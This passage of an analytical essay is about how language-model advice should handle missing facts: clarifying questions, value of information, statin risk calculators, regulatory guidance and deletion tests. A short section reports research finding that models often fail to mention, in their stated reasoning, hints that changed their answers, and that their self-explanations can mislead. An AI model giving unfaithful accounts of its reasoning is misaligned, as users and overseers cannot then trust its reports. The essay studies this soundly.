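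Exam questions are also an imperfect test of how well a model asks for missing information. In one of the medical examples in *INFOGATHERER*, the correct answer is the normal pressures in a patient's right ventricle, which don't depend on the hidden facts about the patient. A model can therefore get it right from medical knowledge alone, without asking good questions.

### When a question isn't worth asking

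Choosing questions by information gain can favour ones that make no difference to the advice. Suppose a cold is equally likely to come from either of two viruses, and the treatment is the same for both. Identifying the virus gains 1 bit. Asking about a warning sign that 5% of such patients have gains only 0.29 bits, but the answer could mean that the patient needs to go to hospital.

The value of information avoids this problem by counting only improvements in the final decision. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. The system lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answer to each candidate question and scores the reply it could then give. It asks a question only if the expected improvement in its reply outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering.

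On ambiguous questions, a version of the system that used information gain was about as accurate but asked more clarifying questions. In a simulated kitchen, an assistant had to cook for someone with unstated preferences. The system satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

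The system also asked fewer questions when users could easily correct a wrong answer, because a correction provides the same information as a reply to a question. This supports answering first under an assumption, but only if the model states the assumption. A simulated user with a precisely specified goal can detect a wrong answer, but a person who isn't told that the model assumed a normal blood pressure won't know to correct it.

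More reasoning didn't make an ordinary model ask more questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, the model asked very few. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to work out its answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

### Training models to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask clarifying questions at the right times. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and learns from the rewards they earn. The model received a reward for a correct final answer and two other rewards.

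One rewards useful questions. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward depends on

log(probability with the reply) − log(probability without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the difference is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reply doesn't help, the difference is zero.

The other rewards asking at the right time. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous question directly or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns no bonus.

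The researchers tested a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about financial tables. After this training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Supervised training on example conversations had produced a model that never asked. When the researchers prompted the original model to choose between asking and answering, it asked about 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones.

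Even a 26% rate leads to many unnecessary clarifying questions, because only 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous. At these rates, the original question would already have been clear in about three in five of the conversations where the model asked for clarification.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models trained to clarify software tasks. After supervised training on 3,000 examples, the model often asked about details already in the task description, and it asked questions that would fit almost any task. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to correct both problems.

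This kind of training is harder to do for everyday advice. Li and colleagues needed the correct answer to every question and a label for whether the question was ambiguous. Nobody has such labels for questions like whether a particular person should accept a job offer.

### Where the comparison with calculators fails

A conversation has no fixed list of inputs. Everyday advice is most like 20 Questions, the only domain Huang and colleagues used where they couldn't define a smallest set of missing facts in advance. Whether a job offer is good may depend on salary, commuting time, a partner's work or a sick parent. A model can state how its advice depends on the facts it has identified, but it can't guarantee that those are all the relevant facts.

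A language model also lacks a validated distribution of the missing facts. Researchers can check an imputation model against patients' records, but a language model's estimates of plausible salaries or blood pressures come from its training text, and nobody has checked them against the people who use the model. People may leave facts out for a reason. Someone who doesn't mention diabetes probably doesn't have it, but someone who doesn't mention drinking may drink a lot.

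Many questions have no agreed threshold for action. NICE sets one for offering statins, but no guideline sets how much extra pay justifies a longer commute. The model can work out the value at which its advice would change and leave the judgement to the user. For example, it could answer that the new job pays more after travel costs only if the user now earns less than £41,000.

Finally, a model's stated probabilities may not be calibrated. *INFOGATHERER* answers only when its belief in one option is at least 0.85, so if its beliefs were calibrated, at least 85% of its answers would be correct. With GPT-5-nano, it got 69% of all the medical questions right, so its beliefs were too high unless it abstained on at least 18% of them. Abbasian and colleagues say that their program's weights aren't calibrated clinical probabilities.

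These differences matter less if a model only checks whether its advice changes between the lowest and highest plausible values of a missing fact. The model still has to identify the fact and choose sensible limits, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely each value is.

For some questions, a model can avoid much of the problem by calling a validated calculator, which has a fixed list of inputs and a tested formula. The model can also use the inputs as a checklist without running the formula. Someone who asks about statins is unlikely to mention kidney disease or migraine, but both are inputs to QRISK3.

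However, a model that uses a risk calculator also relies on its defaults. If the model leaves cholesterol blank in QRISK3 without telling the user, it passes on an unstated assumption about their cholesterol. The model also has to choose a calculator that suits the user's country and check that the user is eligible. For most questions people ask, from job offers to family disputes, no validated calculator exists.

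### Three answers about a statin

Suppose a 60-year-old woman who smokes asks a language model whether she needs a statin, but doesn't give her blood pressure or cholesterol. Her doctors use SCORE2 and offer a statin when the ten-year risk is at least 10%. She is the smoker from the SCORE2 example, whose risk is 11.2% with her own readings and 8.2% with average ones.

A silent guess could read:

> You probably don't need a statin at the moment. Your ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is about 8%, and doctors usually offer statins from 10%. Stopping smoking would lower your risk further.

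A generic disclaimer could read:

> Statins lower cholesterol and can prevent heart attacks and strokes in some people. Whether one is right for you depends on many factors. This is general information, not medical advice, so I recommend consulting your doctor.

An answer with a statement of dependence could read:

> It depends on your blood pressure and cholesterol. With average readings, your ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke would be about 8%, just under the 10% at which your doctors offer a statin. If your upper blood pressure number is around 150, your risk would be about 11%, and it would be worth asking about one. A pharmacy can often check your blood pressure, and a blood test will show your cholesterol. This assumes that you don't have diabetes and have never had heart disease or a stroke. Stopping smoking will help whatever the results are.

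The silent guess is wrong for this woman, whose blood pressure is 150. It is also the answer most likely to keep her from learning this, because it gives her no reason to get her blood pressure measured.

The disclaimer is true, but it would be equally true for a 30-year-old who has never smoked. It mentions "many individual factors" without naming any. The instructions for a medical assistant in *MIRA* (2026), a test of health answers in Chinese and English, forbid such fixed disclaimers. They also tell the assistant to explain why someone needs a professional assessment instead of only telling them to see a doctor.

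The longer answer names the two missing facts, gives advice for two cases and explains how to get the readings. It combines several of the options in the table. The advice about blood pressure is conditional, the sentence about diabetes states an assumption, and the advice on smoking doesn't depend on anything missing. The model could have asked for her readings first, but if she didn't know them, she would have learned nothing from that reply. She can still send them after reading the longer answer if she has them.

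The model should get the figures from a calculator, running it once with average readings and once with a blood pressure of 150. Without a calculator, it could leave out the numbers and say that her age and smoking put her near the threshold and that high blood pressure would probably put her above it.

A language model could also use a formula that doesn't need the readings. *Accurate machine learning-based CVD risk prediction in primary care* tested small formulas with only two to four inputs. Most had a C-index of 0.70 to 0.71, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for SCORE2. The formulas without blood pressure and cholesterol did about as well as those with them. She would still need the readings to find out whether her risk is above or below 10%.

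If the threshold were 5%, the model could leave out the two cases and just tell her to discuss a statin with her doctor, because about 95% of her plausible risks are above that level.

### When advice should come first

Suppose someone has had crushing chest pressure for 20 minutes, it is spreading to their left arm, and they are sweating. They describe this to a language model and ask whether it could be heartburn. They don't mention their age, medical history or medicines, but a good reply begins with advice to call an ambulance, before any questions.

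The missing facts would change the probability of a heart attack without changing the advice to call an ambulance. Suppose calling is worthwhile if the probability is above 1%, and the missing facts could put it anywhere from 5% to 60%. The person should call in every case, and each question delays treatment. Whether to take aspirin while waiting does depend on a missing fact, since the person may be allergic to it, but the emergency operator can ask about that.

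*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of how completely medical chatbots answer, gives its lowest score to replies that leave out emergency warning signs. *PROPER Agents* (2026) instructs a clinical assistant to cover important missing points unprompted if a message suggests urgency or possible harm. If the assistant needs details about the patient, it may ask at most one question.

Whether a message is urgent can depend on a fact the user left out. Someone who writes only that they have a bad headache probably doesn't need an ambulance, but they do if it came on suddenly and was the worst of their life. A language model can start its reply by telling them to call an ambulance if that describes their headache, then ask how long they have had it and what they have taken for it.

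## Whether advice should say what it depends on

A statement of dependence is a sentence in advice that identifies a missing fact and how it would change the conclusion. The 60-year-old smoker who asked about a statin was told that if her upper blood pressure number was around 150, her risk would be about 11%, above her doctors' threshold. That gives her a reason to have her blood pressure measured. But it also makes the answer longer, and if every answer had a warning, people could stop reading the warnings.

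### What the reader can do with it

The person reading the advice often knows the missing fact. QRISK3 treats a patient without a smoking record as a non-smoker, so if a woman who smokes heavily has no such record, its estimate of her risk is less than half what it should be. She knows that she smokes, so a line reading "This assumes that you don't smoke" would let her correct the error in seconds.

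Doctors need prompting too. In guidance reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because nothing prompted them to act. When a calculator fills in a missing input, the second error is the more likely of the two. The invented calculator gives the 55-year-old without a blood pressure reading a risk of 9.5%, just under the 10% threshold, so nobody has an obvious reason to take one. But among 1,000 such people, about 430 have blood pressure high enough to put them over the threshold.

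Saying what advice depends on also lets people judge whether a test is worth having. The adopted patient's family history, for example, matters only if their personal threshold is between 4.7% and 26.9%. Only the patient knows how much they mind the side effects, so a model should not silently decide for them that the family history isn't worth tracing.

### Longer answers and skipped warnings

QRISK3 has about twenty fields. Someone who gives only their age, sex and smoking status leaves most of them blank, and an answer with a sentence about each blank field would make the advice hard to find.

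Long answers may also mislead readers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each one was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. A long list of caveats might therefore make a weak answer look well researched.

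People also get used to warnings. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts in prescribing software. Many of those overrides were probably right, because many alerts didn't apply to the patient. But if only one warning in twenty matters, a reader who checks all twenty makes nineteen unnecessary checks, and will eventually skip a warning that matters.

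The obvious reply is to give fewer warnings and put the important ones first. The FDA similarly recommends that developers of clinical software avoid information overload, prioritize the information most relevant to the decision, and make further detail available. This is reasonable design advice, but it isn't evidence that people read a single well-chosen sentence in a chatbot's answer. We can't infer that from the studies of alerts either, since a doctor may see dozens of alerts a day.

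### Worry and lost trust

Telling people about uncertainty can upset or confuse them without helping them. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), a review of earlier research, describes small focus groups in which women looked at a graph, with a confidence interval, of how much mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer. The interval confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust in the information. Women in the more-educated groups accepted it more readily and generally thought patients should see it.

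The same review covers studies of how people react when a government gives a range for an environmental health risk. Across these studies, 25% to 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Larger experiments have found that giving a range reduces trust only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. People read short news-style texts on topics such as climate change and immigration. Some texts gave only a figure, some added a numerical range, and some expressed the uncertainty in words. Most of the loss of trust came from the verbal versions. People's prior beliefs about a topic affected how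 much they trusted the figure, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar pattern with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. Giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly or not at all, and didn't change trust in the source. Saying that a number was uncertain, but not by how much, slightly lowered trust in both.

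So a vague admission of uncertainty seems to reduce trust more than a precise one does. This is mildly encouraging for statements of dependence, which are usually closer to the precise kind ("about 8% with average readings, about 11% if your pressure is around 150"). But the experiments used public statistics, and people may react differently to their own risk of a heart attack. The experiments also measured trust rather than worry, and someone can trust a number completely and still be very worried by it.

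The best reply to the objection that mentioning a missing blood pressure will worry readers is that they can get it measured, whereas they can't do anything about a confidence interval. That seems right to me for a reading that takes five minutes and much less right for a test with a three-month wait, but no trial supports it.

Protecting trust is also an odd goal here, because a reader should trust a risk of 9.5% less if the blood pressure used to calculate it is a guess. It is more useful to ask whether people come to doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

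### Hedges from language models

More direct evidence comes from *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers contained a first-person hedge like the one in the title, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance, so small changes in wording may matter.

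Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations usually overestimated its accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So hedges help if they appear more often on answers that are more likely to be wrong.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. If all 100 carry the same disclaimer, it doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. If only 30 carry a hedge, including 16 of the wrong ones, the reader can catch most of the errors by checking those 30.

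Advice that states what it depends on shows the reader which fact to check. With only an "I may be wrong", even a well-placed one, a reader may consult a doctor or a search engine when they only needed to mention that they take warfarin. A model can state what its advice depends on even when it is entirely confident, for example when it has the formula but lacks an input.

No published experiment appears to have directly compared people who read a general hedge with people who read advice that names a specific missing fact. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give volunteers one of the three statin answers from the previous section at random, offer everyone a free blood pressure check and count who takes it. If 20% took it after reading the answer with an unstated guess and 30% after reading the one that said what it depended on, about 290 people in each group would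 usually be enough to detect the difference. A better version would also count unnecessary tests and ask people how worried they were.

### False precision

Naming the value at which advice changes can make the advice look more exact than it is. The invented calculator puts the 55-year-old's switching point, where risk crosses the 10% threshold, at a blood pressure of about 134 mmHg. If people it puts at 10% really have a risk of 11.9%, the correct switching point is about 120. If their real risk is 8.3%, it is about 147. An error of about two percentage points in the risk therefore moves the switching point by more than 13 mmHg in either direction.

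Real formulas can be off by more than that. When Pate and colleagues changed how they built a QRISK-type model, women whose estimated risks had been 9% to 10% got new estimates ranging from 4.4% to 16.3%. A patient who reads "only if your pressure is above 134" and then measures 132 could be falsely reassured.

Leaving the statement out doesn't fix the false precision, though. The 9.5% figure alone has the same formula error and also relies on a guessed blood pressure, and the patient can't see either problem. A better fix is to describe cases instead of a cut-off, for example "with an average reading you'd be just under the threshold, and with a high one you'd probably be over it". This loses some detail that the formula can't really support.

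### Who takes the blame

Companies have an interest in adding caveats, whether or not the caveats inform anyone. If a chatbot gives bad advice with the caveat "this depends on your individual circumstances", its developer can argue that the user should have known better.

General disclaimers deserve this criticism more than specific statements do. A disclaimer that fits every answer can't be wrong, so it commits the developer to nothing. But when a model names blood pressure as the fact that matters, someone can point out the mistake if the patient's kidney disease mattered more.

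Even when advice says specifically what it depends on, the user may not be able to get that information. Many low-income Americans without insurance, for example, don't get the cholesterol tests they need. Telling them that the answer depends on their cholesterol is accurate but not much use. They also need the best answer available without the test, and perhaps a way to get the test cheaply. In such cases the objection seems to me partly correct, and better wording won't fully answer it.

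### Whether the model's account is true

Language models don't always give the real reasons for their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old now, but the problem also applies when a model says what its advice depends on. A model could tell someone that its advice depends on their blood pressure when the anxious tone of their message had influenced the advice more.

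"I would have answered differently if your blood pressure had been higher" is a claim about the model, while "The right decision is different if your blood pressure is higher" is a claim about the patient. The reader mostly needs the second claim, and can confirm it with a formula or a guideline regardless of how the model arrived at its answer.

This reply works well for statins but poorly for job offers, where no formula exists. A user can still supply the missing fact and see whether the advice changes as predicted, and developers can run the same test on a large scale before release. But passing this test shows only that the model is consistent, and it might still be wrong about which facts matter.

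### What the existing rules ask for

None of the main rules and policies requires a full statement of dependence, though several ask for parts of one.

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist for researchers who publish a new risk calculator. The version with explanations, *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), asks developers to describe how users should handle poor-quality or unavailable inputs when they apply the model. If developers plan for missing values to be imputed at that point, they should also evaluate the imputation method and report the results. Under a companion item, they should state whether users will have to do anything to handle the input data, and what expertise users need.

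This would fix much of what went wrong with older calculators, whose developers often hadn't considered the question. But it is a standard for scientific articles, so a developer could follow it by writing "we replace a missing blood pressure with the average for the patient's age" and testing how well that works, and the patient would still see 9.5% with no explanation. The item also applies only to people who develop a model, not to those who evaluate someone else's.

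American law addresses this question indirectly. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, support health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. These conditions are binding, but they don't mention missing data.

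FDA gives its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that isn't binding. It recommends that the software's output give professionals the relevant knowns and unknowns about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. Two of its examples involve missing data:

- Software that lists treatment options for kidney failure tells the doctor whether any expected information was missing from the patient's record.
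- Software that suggests follow-up for a lung disease from the patient's daily step count points out limitations, such as days without step data, that could affect its suggestions.

The kidney example requires only a notice that something is missing. The lung example also connects what is missing to the recommendation, but the software still doesn't have to explain how the recommendation would change.

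Software that shows a doctor what information it lacks is more likely to escape device regulation, on the reasoning that the doctor can then use their own judgement. This disclosure shifts responsibility to the doctor, which is uncomfortable but is what Congress intended. FDA limits the shift in two ways. Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device, because FDA thinks the doctor doesn't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients or caregivers also counts as a device, whatever it discloses.

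The guidance contains little else for patients. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) lists consumer-facing tools among the subjects the guidance leaves out, and FDA refers developers of such tools to its older policies. The statutory conditions also depend on what a developer intends the software for, so it is unclear how they apply to a general-purpose chatbot when someone asks it about statins.

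The most detailed expectations for chatbots come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The February 2025 version included the default "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This default and the one on expressing uncertainty were guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, which context can override without an explicit request. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should work out which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals. This resembles checking whether a missing input matters, but it concerns what the user wants rather than facts such as their blood pressure.

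OpenAI has revised the document several times since then. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI introduced the current version, dated 29 October, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). That version has five core values, and saying what advice depends on serves two of them. One is honesty and transparency, which covers being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. The other is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

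The new version also has more guidance on ambiguous requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises it as "cover all your bases if possible and seek clarification as needed". Covering all bases would usually mean giving a conditional answer. A new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations and memories, which could fill some gaps without a question. If the user mentioned a blood pressure reading in March, the model may only need to ask whether it is still about right.

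Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. The constitution says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, but it also lists needless caveats among the failures of an over-cautious model. These two demands are in tension when facts are missing, so Claude has to judge which caveats are needed.

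The two documents are not legally binding, and they are weak evidence of how the models behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as a target, not a claim about present behaviour. The tests in the section on language models are better evidence. In those tests, systems from both companies often answered without a fact they needed.

### Stating only the gaps that matter

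A narrower proposal, which would meet several of the objections, is to mention a missing fact only if some plausible value of it would change what the reader should do. The answer to the smoker would mention her blood pressure if her threshold were 10%, but not if it were 5%, because her risk is very probably above 5% anyway. Answers would stay short, and each remaining warning would be worth reading, even if it caused worry, because it could change the reader's plans.

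Taken literally, though, "could change the decision" covers too many missing facts. In the earlier comparison of four missing facts, the postcode had an even chance of reversing the decision but was hardly worth knowing, while the inherited condition was well worth knowing despite its 5% chance. Ranking missing facts by the value of information would leave out the postcode and keep the inherited condition, but it requires estimates of how likely each possible answer is, and a language model's estimates may be poor. For everyday advice, a rougher test may be enough, such as whether the reader would be upset to find out later that nobody had mentioned the missing fact.

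When facts change the advice only in combination, a model should name them together. Suppose a patient might have two risk factors and should be treated only if both are present. A model that checks them one at a time would mention neither. It should say, "You probably don't need treatment, unless you have both of these."

The model also lacks the reader's threshold. It can use the guideline's threshold and state this in the answer, so a reader who feels differently about the treatment can ask again. That adds one clause, which seems acceptable.

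A harder problem is that if the answer doesn't mention cholesterol, the reader can't tell whether the model checked and found that it made no difference, or overlooked it. Someone who expected cholesterol to matter may distrust the answer or pay for a test they don't need. The model could briefly address the most obvious omissions, such as by saying "your cholesterol wouldn't change this". This departs from the strict version of the proposal, but it's also useful to know that a test is unnecessary.

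The proposal is also harder for a model to follow than general hedging, such as adding "I may be wrong" to every answer, because the model must know which gaps are harmless in order to leave out only those. When Watanabe and colleagues tested this in February 2026, the four models described earlier recognised between 11% and 57% of the cases that the known facts left open. Models that miss so many of these cases would confidently leave out warnings that people needed. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better in September, but it had a calculator and a complete list of inputs. The narrower rule is therefore safest for risk calculators, which can use their own formula to check exactly whether a gap is harmless, and for language models that call such a calculator.

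## Testing a tool with inputs removed

A test on complete cases shows how well a tool works when nothing is missing. If people will use the tool with some inputs missing, the test cases should lack the same kinds of inputs, and testers should handle the gaps the way the finished tool will. Statisticians developed this rule for risk calculators, and much of it also applies to language models.

Suppose researchers validate the calculator with multiple imputation. It predicts an average risk of 11.4% for patients like the adopted one, and 11.4% of them turn out to have the disease, so the calibration looks perfect. A clinic then installs the calculator with a simpler rule that fills each blank with the most common answer. Since 70% of these patients have no family history, the software enters "no" for family history and reports a risk of 4.7%. The validation study could not have detected this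 error because it never used the clinic's rule.

### Matching validation to use

Tsvetanova and colleagues measured the effect of such mismatches in 600 simulated scenarios, running each one 100 times. Each scenario had 100,000 patients for development, another 100,000 for validation, and a disease that affected 20% of patients. The calculator had two inputs, one of which was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. The researchers varied why it was missing, sometimes using different reasons in development and validation.

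They judged each combination of methods by how much worse the calculator did in use than the true formula would have done with the same gaps, and by whether validation gave an unbiased estimate of the calculator's performance in use. The table shows what worked for five ways of using a calculator.

| In use, the clinic... | Development should use | Validation should use |
|---|---|---|
| Requires complete data | Complete data, or multiple imputation that includes the outcome | Complete data, or multiple imputation that includes the outcome |
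| Fills in the average or most common value | The same method | The same method |
| Uses regression imputation | The same method | The same method |
| Uses multiple imputation without the outcome | The same method | The same method |
| Uses pattern submodels | Pattern submodels | Pattern submodels |

Multiple imputation suits the first row because it estimates the results researchers would have got with no data missing. But a clinic that allows missing inputs needs to know how the calculator performs without them.

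When the chance of an input being missing depended on its own value and on the other input, no method of handling the gaps in validation gave an unbiased estimate for a calculator that requires complete data. This was true whether or not the chance also depended on the outcome. Only validation data without gaps gave the right answer, so researchers who suspect this kind of missingness may have to measure the input in some of the patients who lack it.

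The bias in validation depended mainly on how the validators handled missing inputs, and much less on how the developers had handled them. An outside team can therefore test an existing calculator fairly by handling missing inputs the way the clinic does, even if the developers used a different method.

These results are partly true by definition. The researchers never used a calculator in a clinic, so they treated its performance in the validation data as its performance there. Validating with the clinic's own method therefore had zero bias. The informative results are that other validation methods usually did worse, and that calculators developed with a different method usually lost calibration.

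Tsvetanova and colleagues also used real records of 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, of whom 204 died within 90 days. A measure of lung function was missing for 18% of patients. The choice between regression and multiple imputation mattered less in these data. If the clinic was going to use either one, validating with the other gave similar results, while filling in averages or dropping incomplete records gave quite different ones. The registry had already removed every variable missing more than 20% of its values, which may have made the methods look more alike than they are.

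QRISK breaks the rule because its developers handled missing data one way and the calculator handles it another. They used multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits a tool for patients with complete data, but in use QRISK fills blanks with averages and common values. Tsvetanova and colleagues think a calculator like this should ideally have two versions, one for patients with complete data and one for everyone else, though developers rarely make both.

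Hoogland and colleagues argue that developers should supply a calculator together with its method for filling in missing values (imputation). They compared three approaches: using formulas with fewer inputs, averaging the risk over the possible values, and filling in plausible values. Filling in values gave the best predictions overall, according to Statistics Views' *Layman's abstract for paper on handling missing predictor values*. This approach also lets a doctor see what the calculator has assumed about the patient.

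### A deletion test for language models

Testers should also give a language model the same instructions, and any search tool or calculator, that it will have in use. In the diagnosis test *MediQ* (2024), models never asked for more information unless their instructions offered the option. A test with that option would provide little evidence of how a product without it behaves.

A deletion test could work as follows:

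1. Collect cases that contain every fact needed for a firm answer.
2. Delete one fact from each case, along with any other detail that reveals it.
3. Ask the model for advice. Record the advice and whether it includes a statement of dependence about the deleted fact.
4. Restore the fact with several plausible values, using a new conversation for each, and record the advice again.
5. Count the fact as important if the advice differs between values.

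For the 55-year-old in the invented calculator example, the tester could delete the blood pressure, then restore it as 110, 130 and 150, which give risks of 7.2%, 9.5% and 12.5%. With a 10% threshold, the advice should change between 130 and 150, so the model should have mentioned that blood pressure was missing. It wouldn't need to mention this if the threshold were 20%, because the advice should be the same at all three values.

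Suppose a tester does this with 100 cases and gets these invented results:

| | Model flagged the deleted fact | Model didn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact changes the advice | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Fact doesn't change the advice | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model caught 30 of the 40 gaps that mattered (75%), and 30 of its 50 flags were right (60%). The tester needs both figures because a model that flagged every deleted fact would catch all 40 important gaps, but only 40% of its flags would be right. If a model flagged half of the cases at random, about 40% of its flags would also be right, but it would catch only about half of the important gaps.

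The 60% figure depends on how many of the deleted facts matter. This model flags three-quarters of the important gaps and a third of the unimportant ones. If only 10 of the 100 deletions had mattered, the same rates would give about 8 correct flags and 30 unnecessary ones, so only about 20% of the flags would be right. A test with many important deletions will therefore make a model's warnings look more useful than they will be in ordinary conversations.

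A hundred cases is also a small test. With 30 of 40 important gaps caught, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

### Deciding whether the advice changed

The fifth step can compare the model's own advice or the correct advice. A model that hasn't learned the statin threshold might give the same advice at every blood pressure. Omitting blood pressure would then be consistent with the model's advice but still wrong for the patient.

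For clinical scores, a program can determine the correct answer. Vera Zúñiga used code that computes the lowest and highest scores the unknown inputs allow and checks whether both fall in the same risk category. A tester can use such code to label every deletion important or unimportant without asking the model. For a job offer, the tester would have to rely on human judges or on the model's own consistency.

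Language models also vary their answers at random, which can look like an effect of the restored fact. Suppose a model gives its usual advice 90% of the time whatever the patient's blood pressure. If the tester restores the blood pressure using four different values and runs each once, there is a 34% chance that the four answers won't all agree. The tester would then wrongly conclude that blood pressure affected the advice.

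Running each version several times reduces this problem. For their evaluation in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as changing the model's behavior if it made the behavior at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. They left out the cases in between. A deletion test could use similar limits, though a tester who leaves out the cases in between should report how many there were.

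The restored values also have to fit the rest of the case. An HbA1c of 11% makes little sense for a patient recorded as not having diabetes, and the contradiction, rather than the value itself, might change the model's answer.

### Whether explanations predict behavior

A statement that a model's answer depends on a fact is a prediction of what the answer would be if the fact were different. Researchers test such predictions by changing the input and checking the answer.

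Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain characteristics had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

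(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations add 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. So the explanations contained information about how the models decided, but most of the prediction errors remained.

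Qwen3-32B scored 36%, while always predicting its most likely answer would have scored 78%, so random variation explains only part of the shortfall.

Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained this choice by citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

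The explanations were much more informative for diabetes (43%) than for moral dilemmas (6%). This suggests that what a model says its advice depends on may be more reliable in medical advice than in advice about family disputes, though both figures come from short cases with a fixed list of facts. In the breast cancer cases, explanations were most likely to mislead when the changed fact was radiation therapy. Tumor grade affected the models' answers most, but explanations were no more likely than average to mislead when it changed. A model may therefore describe the main reason for its advice correctly and be wrong about a lesser one.

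The predictors in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behavior in responses to real users' prompts, where nobody knew the cause in advance. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses because the function's parameters had misleading names, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

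They then trained two models on thousands of such experiments. The models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behavior, and they also improved on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the trained models' behavior but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and these claims were often wrong. A statement of dependence is also a specific claim about what would change the answer, so it can be wrong even when it is precise.

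Good results on one kind of test may not carry over to another. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the question, but by only 2 points on more general questions. A model may accurately report how a planted hint affected its answer and still be wrong about the effect of a missing blood pressure reading.

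Researchers disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in two small models. Developers can improve advice without settling this, because a model can use trial runs with a low and a high value for an input to state how its advice depends on that input.

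### Guessing from what is left

A model can often guess the right answer from the facts that remain. Huang and colleagues found that a fairly small model got most MediQ cases right without asking any questions.

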